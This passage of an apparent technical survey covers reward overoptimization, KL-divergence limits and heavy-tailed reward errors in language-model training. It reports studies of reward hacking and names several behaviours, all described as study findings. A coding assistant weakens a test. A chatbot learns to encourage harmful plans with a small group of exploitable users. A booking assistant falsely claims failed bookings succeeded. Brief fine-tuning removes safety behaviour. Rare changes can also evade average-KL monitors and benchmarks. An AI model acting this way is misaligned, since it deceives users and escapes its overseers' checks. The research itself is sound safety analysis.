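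The experiment does not confirm the formula, because the most successful variant restarted the policy from the original model in every round, so its distances didn't accumulate across rounds. (Bai and colleagues had also restarted their policies this way.) The variant closest to the formula, in which each round continued from the previous policy, did worst. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. However, the formula assumes short rounds, and each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, with the policy already past its peak. Wolf and colleagues conclude that an overoptimized policy is hard to recover, and that early stopping is especially important when the policy isn't reset.

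Before training a new reward model on fresh comparisons, developers can also use them to test the old one on the responses the policy now writes. If its accuracy there is close to chance, more training against it is pointless. This test depends on the labelers' judgment. Wolf and colleagues took their labels from the gold model, but human labelers who overrate long answers will teach the same bias to every new reward model and approve of the results each time.

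## What if the reward's errors have heavy tails?

If very large reward errors are common enough under the reference policy, a KL limit doesn't protect against them. Some policy can then reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its gold reward is no better than at the start. The reward models that researchers have tested don't seem to have such errors, and a developer can rule them out by capping the reward. But even with a cap, the gold reward can fall if bad responses get more erratic scores than good ones.

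### How a tiny divergence buys a large error

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x increases. Formally, exp(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws and log-normal distributions have heavy tails. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, and so does any distribution with a largest possible value.

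The σ√(2K) cap on the error came from an inequality that contains the reference policy's average of exp(tε), where ε is the error. If the error has a heavy tail, this average is infinite for every positive t, so the inequality gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, for any target average reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. With a light tail, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does.

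To construct such a policy, they pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses with an error above t to c/t, for some constant c. They leave the relative probabilities of these responses unchanged and scale all other responses down slightly. Each favored response contributes more than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

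With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls toward zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for t of at least 1. Errors above a threshold t then average 1.5t. The reference policy writes a response with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. Raising that probability to 1% costs 0.15 nats and adds 0.01 × 1,500 = 15 to the average proxy reward. Responses with errors above 100,000 have a probability of one in 10¹⁵, and raising it to 0.01% adds the same 15 for only 0.0024 nats. Light-tailed errors with the same variance (0.75) make the same gain far more expensive:

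| Distribution of the error | KL divergence needed to add 15 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 150 nats |
| Exponential | 14 nats |
| Power law, using errors above 1,000 | 0.15 nats |
| Power law, using errors above 100,000 | 0.0024 nats |

Kwa and colleagues show that the construction also works for language models. A language model adds one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can produce any chosen distribution over finished texts. It also follows that the penalized objective has no optimum. The total Z in the exponential formula is infinite at every β, and a policy can always improve its score by making extreme responses rarer and more extreme.

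The average gold reward hardly changes. If the favored responses are 10 points worse than average, giving them a probability of 1% lowers the average gold reward by 0.1, and a probability of 0.01% lowers it by 0.001. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, but here that means training fails to improve the gold reward. In the second case, the policy still writes ordinary responses 99.99% of the time, which a practitioner might consider harmless unless the rare response is dangerous.

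### Why the gold reward stops improving

Under a limit on KL divergence, a policy could in principle improve its responses and also exploit the reward a little. Kwa and colleagues argue that the exploitation would crowd out the improvement. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme the exploitation is. In the power-law example, a policy might use 1 nat of KL divergence on quality and 0.15 nats on responses with errors above 1,000. Moving 0.03 nats from quality to exploitation raises that threshold to about 2,700 and adds 26 to the proxy reward. It lowers the gold reward by only 0.02, if gold rewards are normal with variance 1. Moving another 0.03 nats adds even more to the proxy reward. They therefore think that capping or targeting the KL divergence will probably leave the gold reward about where it started. They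 are less sure about a fixed penalty, because the proxy reward and the KL divergence may both grow without limit and the gold reward may rise with them.

Plain selection shows the same effect. Let the gold reward be normal with variance 1, let the error follow the power law above independently of it, and keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold:

| Threshold | Share of responses kept | KL (nats) | Average gold reward |
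|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.8 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.03 |

The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error. If the two are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, a very high proxy reward is almost always due to the error alone, so it is weak evidence of a high gold reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's, the average gold reward returns to its starting value in the limit of strict selection on the proxy. Errors that are independent of quality can therefore produce the familiar rise and fall in gold reward if their tails are heavy, but not if they are light.

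In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study errors whose tails fall like exp(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. They prove that the proxy reward of best-of-n sampling grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), and conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But their bound doesn't cover the gold reward, which can still fall back to its starting value because the selection theorem applies to these errors too.

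How soon selection on a proxy goes wrong depends far more on the tail of the proxy's errors than on its accuracy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) measure the correlation between proxy and goal among only the candidates that score highest on the proxy. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong when it turns negative, so that further optimization does harm.

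When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal value rises and then levels off as selection on the proxy gets stronger. If the error follows a power law instead, the average rises at first but then falls back to where it started. For the power-law case, one suggested rule is to never select a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, this allows selecting the top 14%, a KL divergence of only about 2 nats. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, a proxy with the same correlation still ranks the top candidates usefully up to about one in 50 billion.

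Heavy tails in the goal are harmless, or even helpful. If goal and error both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among top candidates approaches 1. If the error's tail is much heavier, that correlation eventually turns negative, even for an almost perfect proxy. In one example, the overall correlation is 0.99999, and the decline begins when selection reaches about one candidate in 4 million, or 15 nats.

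Zhang and colleagues tested how the reward's tail affects reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with a KL penalty against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model, and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. The transformation keeps every pair of responses in the same order, so the reward's accuracy doesn't change.

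With the transformed rewards, the gold reward rose with KL divergence and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Zhang and colleagues think a few extreme scores dominated the updates. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards had a similar effect. Methods that penalize large probability ratios more than KL does worked better. This is direct evidence that two equally accurate rewards can differ greatly in how exploitable they are. But the researchers made the tails heavy on purpose, and the transformation also changed the size of the rewards while the penalty weight stayed at 1.

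### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous because of an outlier.

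Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and its log probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by 0.026 points. If scores are normally distributed, picking high-scoring ordinary responses would raise the average by about five standard deviations at the same divergence.

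The search result is stronger evidence about gibberish than about fluent text. The sequence had 133 tokens, and each required about 10 nats of KL, roughly as much as picking tokens at random. For a sequence like this to become common under a KL penalty of weight β, its score has to exceed the average by about 1,340β, or 134 points when β is 0.1. A readable response with the same score would need far less KL, but the search wasn't designed to find one. The 16,000 sampled texts also contain almost no information about responses that occur once in a billion times. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger search might find heavier tails. They also measured the tail of the reward, and infer from it that the error has a light tail too.

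Measuring a tail is also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated tail indices for the toxicity scores of four language models' outputs. The tail index is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one (a tail of t⁻³ has an index of 1/3). Three plausible findings turned out to be false:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
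- The scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and they gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. After a transformation that removes the upper limit, the indices were between −0.18 and 0.
- One choice of threshold for what counts as the tail made two models look different, but neighboring thresholds did not confirm it.

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index takes at least 1,570 observations in the tail of each sample. Kwa and colleagues have 800, the top 5% of their 16,000 texts. That is enough to distinguish the t⁻³ tail of the worked example from an exponential one, but not to detect slightly heavy tails. Zhou considers their result consistent with his own, and notes that the problem with bounded scores doesn't apply to it because reward models have no built-in limit.

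More recent evidence points the same way but doesn't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues describe commonly used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, which is why they had to create heavy tails artificially. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six current reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. They found that standard families of distributions fit the scores reasonably well on one set of mathematics problems, but these families include heavy-tailed distributions, so the fit alone doesn't show that the tails are light.

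Heavy tails are rarely a concern for many AI judges because their scores have a maximum, as with marks out of ten or the share of criteria a response satisfies. They are more likely when the reward is a real-world outcome. Kwa and colleagues give the example of financial returns, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of systems that change the behavior of the people they serve. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, a recommendation algorithm gradually shifts its user's tastes, and the proxy underestimates the strength of this effect. Proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, yet the candidate with the highest proxy score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

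### Would training find the extreme responses?

The theorems prove that bad policies exist, but training may not reach them. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others, and say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In a run of 2 million responses, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, the reference policy would have only about a 0.2% chance of writing a one-in-a-billion response at least once.

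But a policy can reach an extreme response gradually. If mild versions of a trick earn slightly higher scores, training makes them more common, and the policy can then find stronger versions. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that encourages this. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy to raise its score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The reward model received only the response's raw token numbers, not the prompt, so the policy could search for meaningless token patterns that score well.

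Under a KL penalty, the reward model's score kept rising with KL divergence, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. The training scores also had a thicker upper tail than a normal distribution. These results show that reinforcement learning can exploit a current reward model's weaknesses despite a KL penalty, although under conditions that developers would normally avoid. They are weaker evidence for heavy tails as the theorems define them. An exponential distribution has a thicker tail than a normal one, but it is not heavy-tailed by that definition. The scores also came from policies under attack training, whereas the theorems concern the reference policy.

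### Capping the reward

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward, and the cap has to be low. Every reward is already bounded, as Kwa and colleagues point out, because a model with a limited context length can read only finitely many texts. But a bound in the millions doesn't help at ordinary KL budgets.

In the power-law example, suppose the developer caps errors at 100 and the reference policy reaches the cap with probability one in a million. With a KL budget of 0.15 nats, a policy can raise this probability to about 1.7%, which adds about 1.7 to the average error. With 0.0024 nats, it can add only about 0.05. Without the cap, either budget could allow an increase of 15 or any larger amount, so the cap lets a small KL budget limit the damage again.

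Capping also works in practice. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports PPO runs with different reward ceilings and KL penalties. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate, and lowering the ceiling had a similar effect. The paper also tested smooth S-shaped caps, which worked better when centered so that the starting policy's typical scores fell on the steepest part of the curve. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that policies learn faster from a reward that clearly separates the responses they usually write.

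A developer has to cap the score of each response, because capping the average doesn't help. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward and subtracts a KL penalty. A few extreme responses can bring that function close to its limit with almost no KL divergence, so the only way left to improve the objective is to reduce the divergence. All near-optimal policies then have about the same gold reward as the reference policy.

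Capping rewards discards useful information when very high rewards are accurate. A stock-trading agent should account for rare, huge gains and losses, but clipped rewards give it no incentive to. For an assistant, a low cap would give excellent and merely good responses the same score. A cap also doesn't address modest flaws in the reward. The judge's overrated phrase needed a bonus of less than one standard deviation to become common, and a cap low enough to remove that bonus would also remove most of the useful differences between responses.

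### When light tails are not enough

Light tails don't guarantee that the gold reward keeps rising when errors depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues' example of noisy scores for mediocre responses showed. With heavy tails, this dependence can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a slightly heavier tail for worse outcomes. The average value of the goal then falls without limit as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. Measuring the error's mean and variance at each level of the goal would not reveal the problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies Goodhart effects by their strength.

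Yano and colleagues study a version of the problem that developers can measure. They consider questions with checkable answers and compare the proxy scores of correct and incorrect responses. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest score among n correct responses is roughly μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n), and the highest among n incorrect ones is roughly μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n). Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-n improves at first and later picks mostly incorrect responses. The two maxima meet at about

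$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct responses score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect responses have a standard deviation of 1.2, the reward model scores the correct response higher in 74% of correct–incorrect pairs, and the crossover comes at an n of about 270,000. If their standard deviation is 1.3, that figure is 73%, but the crossover comes at an n of about 260. Neither reward has a heavy tail, and their accuracy differs by only one percentage point, but the first is safe for almost any practical best-of-n while the second fails at a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats.

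This pattern is common in their data. Across the settings they examined, correct responses had higher average scores, and incorrect responses often had the larger variance. In some settings, selection accuracy leveled off or declined as n grew. They propose estimating n* without knowing which answers are correct, by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. For the reward model whose accuracy declined most often, stopping at this estimate saved computation and improved accuracy on the problems where it would otherwise have declined. The assumption fails if the reward model gives incorrect answers the higher average score.

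## Which large changes in behavior fit inside a small KL divergence?

A large change in behavior fits inside a small KL divergence if it depends on a few choices that the reference policy already makes occasionally. Raising the frequency of a behavior from 1% to 90% can take only about 4 nats. The practitioner's third claim, that nothing seriously bad fits inside the budget, therefore does not hold in general. It is more reliable for behavior that takes many unlikely steps. The evidence that training produces harmful changes at a small KL divergence comes mostly from small models and simulated users.

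### What a nat buys in a 2,000-token answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and its KL divergence adds up in the same way. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives the identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here y_{<t} is the text before token t. Each term in the sum over positions measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ, given that text. The terms are averaged over text that the trained policy writes, so a difference after text it never writes adds nothing to the divergence.

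Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, and the answer is 2,000 tokens long. At one point the assistant either repairs the program or quietly weakens the test. The reference policy weakens the test 1% of the time. The trained policy does it 90% of the time, and otherwise writes exactly as the reference policy would after the same choice. The choice costs

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99}=3.8\text{ nats}$$

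and the other 1,999 tokens cost nothing.

Another policy might still repair the program but write in a slightly different style. If its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.05 nats at every token, the total over the whole answer is 100 nats. A divergence of 0.05 nats is about what results from changing a 50–50 choice between two words to 66–34.

| Change | Total KL (nats) | Average per token | Penalty at β = 0.1 |
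|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the test 90% of the time instead of 1% | 3.8 | 0.0019 | 0.38 |
| Slightly different style throughout | 100 | 0.05 | 10 |

A developer who monitors the average KL per token will hardly notice the weakening of the test. If both changes happen in the same run, the average is 0.052, compared with 0.050 for the style change alone. The KL penalty also does little to prevent it. On the scale that Ziegler and colleagues used, where reference rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the style would have to earn 10 standard deviations of extra reward to offset its penalty. For weakening the test to reach 90%, a bonus of 0.68 is enough, because the exponential solution multiplies its odds by exp(0.68/0.1), or about 900.

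The cost would be the same 3.8 nats if the choice were between two greetings.

### How common a rare output can become

The same calculation gives a limit for any kind of output, whether it takes one token or a thousand. If the reference policy produces it with probability p and the trained policy with probability q, the KL divergence is at least

$$q\,\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A policy reaches this minimum by scaling up all outputs of that kind in proportion and scaling down all others in proportion. Solving for q gives the highest probability that a KL budget allows:

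| Probability under the reference policy | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 62% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 52% |

One nat is a tight KL limit by the standards of the experiments so far, yet it allows training to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to about 9.5%. Over ten million conversations in which that output is possible, the reference policy would produce it about ten times, and the trained policy up to about 950,000 times. Starting with a rarer output helps only a little, because the KL divergence needed to reach a given probability grows with the logarithm of the output's rarity. An output that is a thousand times rarer can still reach 5.9%.

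These are upper limits, and a policy approaches them only if the proxy reward favors the output and training samples it. A short run will usually miss a response that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples, but almost any run will sample one that it produces once in a hundred.

### Where training puts its changes

Measurements on real models suggest that ordinary training does change behavior through a small number of tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared 7-billion-parameter chat models with their base models. They had a chat model answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each token in its answers, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions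 and safety disclaimers. The KL divergence was largest at the start of an answer and shrank as the answer went on.

The comparison covers all training after pretraining, including supervised training on example answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It also shows that a model that rambles or repeats the question can differ in only a small share of tokens from one that works as an assistant.

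Some of those few tokens determine whether an assistant helps with a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful instructions. The two chat models began with a stock refusal such as "I cannot" or "I am unable" in more than 96% of cases. The researchers then forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and complete the response. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, so the base models could already continue a refusal once given its opening.

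Qi and colleagues also measured KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of harmful answers that a different model had written. It was much higher in the first few tokens than later. A chat model would almost never write these answers itself, so the measurement shows where training changed the model, not how large its KL penalty would be. They argue that once a policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for what it would write after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the same effect to the training gradient, which shrinks at later positions because the base model already continues a refusal consistently.

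Making a model's answers harmless, or harmful again, can require little KL divergence. If Llama 2's base model gives harmful answers 68.6% of the time, a policy that keeps only the harmless ones needs 1.2 nats on those prompts. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. By the formula above, a change of that size requires at least 3.3 nats on harmful requests. If one request in a hundred were harmful, and nothing else changed, the average over all requests would be 0.03 nats. The actual divergence was surely larger than this minimum, and the six steps were supervised training on harmful answers, which an ordinary reward would not favor. But the example shows that neither a small number of steps nor a small average divergence implies a small change in behavior.

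Some safety training methods concentrate their changes in the opening tokens, but newer ones spread them differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before answering it. Its divergence from a version without the safety training builds up during the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and then fades, though that single decision still governs what follows. With *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which rewards reasoning about safety, the divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to harmful prompts and low on general ones.

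Reinforcement learning for reasoning shows a similar pattern, even without a KL term. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained on math problems with checkable answers. It measured the difference at each token with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that can't exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats). The version trained with SimpleRL barely differed from the base model at more than 98% of token positions. The version trained with DAPO, which has no KL term, barely differed at more than 83%.

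The team then tested whether the few differing positions mattered. The base model wrote solutions to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, but wherever the two models diverged strongly, the trained model chose the next token:

| Trained version | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |

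These accuracies match those of the trained models. In the reverse swap, putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's answers lowered accuracy from about 25% to the base model's 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals.

When training changes the model's choice of token, it mostly promotes one that was already likely under the base model. At positions with high divergence, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and the SimpleRL model's was more than 90% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies the method of Lin and colleagues to reasoning models, also finds that reinforcement learning changes the base model's token distribution much less than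 supervised fine-tuning does. The words it shifts have more to do with calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions.

The useful effects of training depend on a few decisive tokens, just as the test-weakening assistant's behavior does. A KL budget tight enough to rule out every harmful change of this kind would also rule out teaching a base model to refuse, and probably much of the gain in mathematics. KL divergence can't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, so that distinction has to come from the proxy reward.

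### Manipulating one user in fifty

A small average KL divergence can hide a harmful change that affects only some users, as well as one that affects only some words. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for people tempted by things like gambling, drugs or theft. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while the others gave high ratings when it advised against it. Notes on each user's character hinted at which type the user was.

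The researchers trained the model in rounds using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. In each round, the model talked with users, and the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad, then trained the model on both groups. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful plans with those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

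The model learned the difference even faster when the clue was unrelated to character and gameable users differed only in liking red instead of blue. When nothing in the opening message separated the groups, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. In an evenly mixed population, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

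Suppose that the reference policy encourages a harmful plan once in 10,000 replies, and that the trained policy always does so with gameable users. The KL divergence is then 9.2 nats in their conversations and zero elsewhere. If they make up 2% of users, the average over all conversations is 0.18 nats, so a developer who limits or monitors that average would see little change. A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β subtracts 9.2β from the reward in each affected conversation, however small the group is. The model will target the group if the extra rating is larger than that.

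The usual tests missed the change too. With 2% gameable users, the trained model scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Mixing in safety data, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it did improve the benchmark scores. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When the researchers had a second model filter out harmful conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying and steered people away from booking instead. ("Are you sure you want to go?" is not an improbable sentence.)

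The experiment isn't a direct test of a KL budget. KTO has a parameter that works much like β, which Williams and colleagues set to 0.1, but they trained over many rounds, each continuing from the last policy, so the total distance from the original model could grow. Harmful behavior appeared within the first few rounds, and they kept training until ratings leveled off. Language models played the users, and the researchers concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They don't claim that 2% of real users would respond this way. The experiment does show that a small model trained with an ordinary method can find a harmful behavior that only 2% of users reward, and learn to use it only with them.

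### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A policy that stays close to its reference on every prompt may still behave in ways that no trusted person would. The reference is a model trained to predict human text, and developers trust it because they trust the people who wrote the text, or at least trust them not to do certain things. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people it imitates.

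Suppose a person never takes some action, and an imitator trained on a finite amount of the person's behavior gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is good by the usual measure, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. Now suppose a trained policy takes the action half the time. Its divergence from the imitator is 1.6 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Training the imitator makes the person's divergence from the imitator small, and a KL limit controls the policy's divergence from the imitator, but neither controls the policy's divergence from the person, which is the one that matters for safety.

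An imitator is most likely to make this kind of error in situations it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behavior, and halves a program's starting weight for each additional bit of length. They study an agent that maximizes a reward while staying close to this imitator.

1. Pick an event that has not happened yet and is easy to describe. For every program that imitates the person, there is a second program that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible.

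2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward and the code for searching and switching, plus one technical quantity. The second program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the person can favor one over the other. When the event arrives, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief is still on programs that now pursue the reward.

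4. An agent that imitates the person until the event and then pursues the reward therefore pays at most Δ ln 2 nats, or 0.69 nats per bit, however long it continues afterwards.

The bound doesn't depend on how carefully the person behaved or how much data the imitator saw. As data accumulates, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the benefit grows extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

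How much this matters depends on Δ and on the length of the task. If the additional instructions took 300 bits, the switch would increase the KL divergence by up to 208 nats, which no limit for a single chat answer would allow. For an agent that writes a million tokens over its deployment, the same increase is 0.0002 nats per token. The result is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for chatbots.

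The theorem also rests on idealized assumptions. The ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, is impossible to compute, and a language model only loosely resembles it. The agent has to be capable enough to find a nearly optimal policy. The theorem shows only that nearly the highest possible reward is attainable, not that attaining it would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues support that separate premise with other work on agents that gain reward by taking control of how people assign it. They defend the idealization by arguing that Solomonoff induction models extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make people wary of the same failure in systems that reason increasingly well.

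### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The base model served as the reference policy and also played a student in a written conversation, while the agent they trained played the teacher. After each of the student's replies, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

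They first tried an ordinary fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good value. A high-reward strategy outweighed a weak penalty, and a strong penalty kept the agent from learning anything. They replaced it with a policy that couldn't exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which the classifier rated as neutral, at 0.5. Since empty messages are short, many of them fit in one conversation, and the rewards added up. The policy used much of its budget on the first few messages. Once the conversation had a pattern of empty messages, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so each one added very little KL. The policy also used some KL once to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more rewards. With 10 nats, it couldn't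 produce empty messages every time, but it used nearly all of its budget trying, with moderate success.

GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts in pairs:

| Comparison | Preferred the less optimized teacher |
|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 84.7% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 88.7% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 82.3% |

When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, the average divergence per token halved, but silent messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to consider the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

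They also use the result to estimate how far the policy is from real people. Raising a behavior's probability from one in 22,000 conversations to certainty takes about 10 nats of KL divergence. They find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations of this kind. If they are right, the policy is within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people being imitated, as the theory predicts.

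The evidence is modest. It comes from six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that hadn't learned to get much reward, and they used a crude reward that no one would use for a real assistant. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that neither the base model nor the training was strong enough to test the theorem. The theorem relies on a behavior being simple because it earns the highest reward. Silence probably did earn the highest reward, but that isn't why it is simple. The experiment does support the more ordinary part of the argument, that an imitator gives simple, repetitive patterns more probability than people do, and that reinforcement learning can find those patterns and amplify them within a small KL budget.

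### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the reference policy and keeping the KL limit. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the explanations it still considers possible. A pessimistic imitator uses the lowest prediction from the more plausible explanations. If three equally plausible explanations give an action probabilities of 0, 2% and 4%, the ordinary imitator gives it 2%, which training can amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero, so no policy with a finite KL divergence can take that action.

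When the explanations disagree, the pessimistic predictions add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to stop and ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues show that as long as the true explanation of the person's behavior stays among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is within the same KL divergence of the person. Ordinary imitation lacks this guarantee. The true explanation stays plausible with high probability if the threshold for plausibility is low enough. Two of the same researchers and a colleague had shown earlier that the probability of asking for help goes to zero over time, fast enough that the sum of its cubes is finite.

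No one has built such an imitator for language models. The exact version can't be computed. The researchers suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, though they wouldn't rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. The imitator would also need people to answer its questions. It would rule out excellent but unfamiliar actions along with bad ones, so a system that follows it might never do much that the demonstrators wouldn't.

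### What the penalty does prevent

The practitioner's best reply is that very improbable text incurs a large KL penalty. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, the penalty is usually meant to keep responses plausible and prevent the degenerate text that overoptimization would otherwise produce. Kwa and colleagues found an extreme case of such text, high-scoring gibberish at 1,340 nats.

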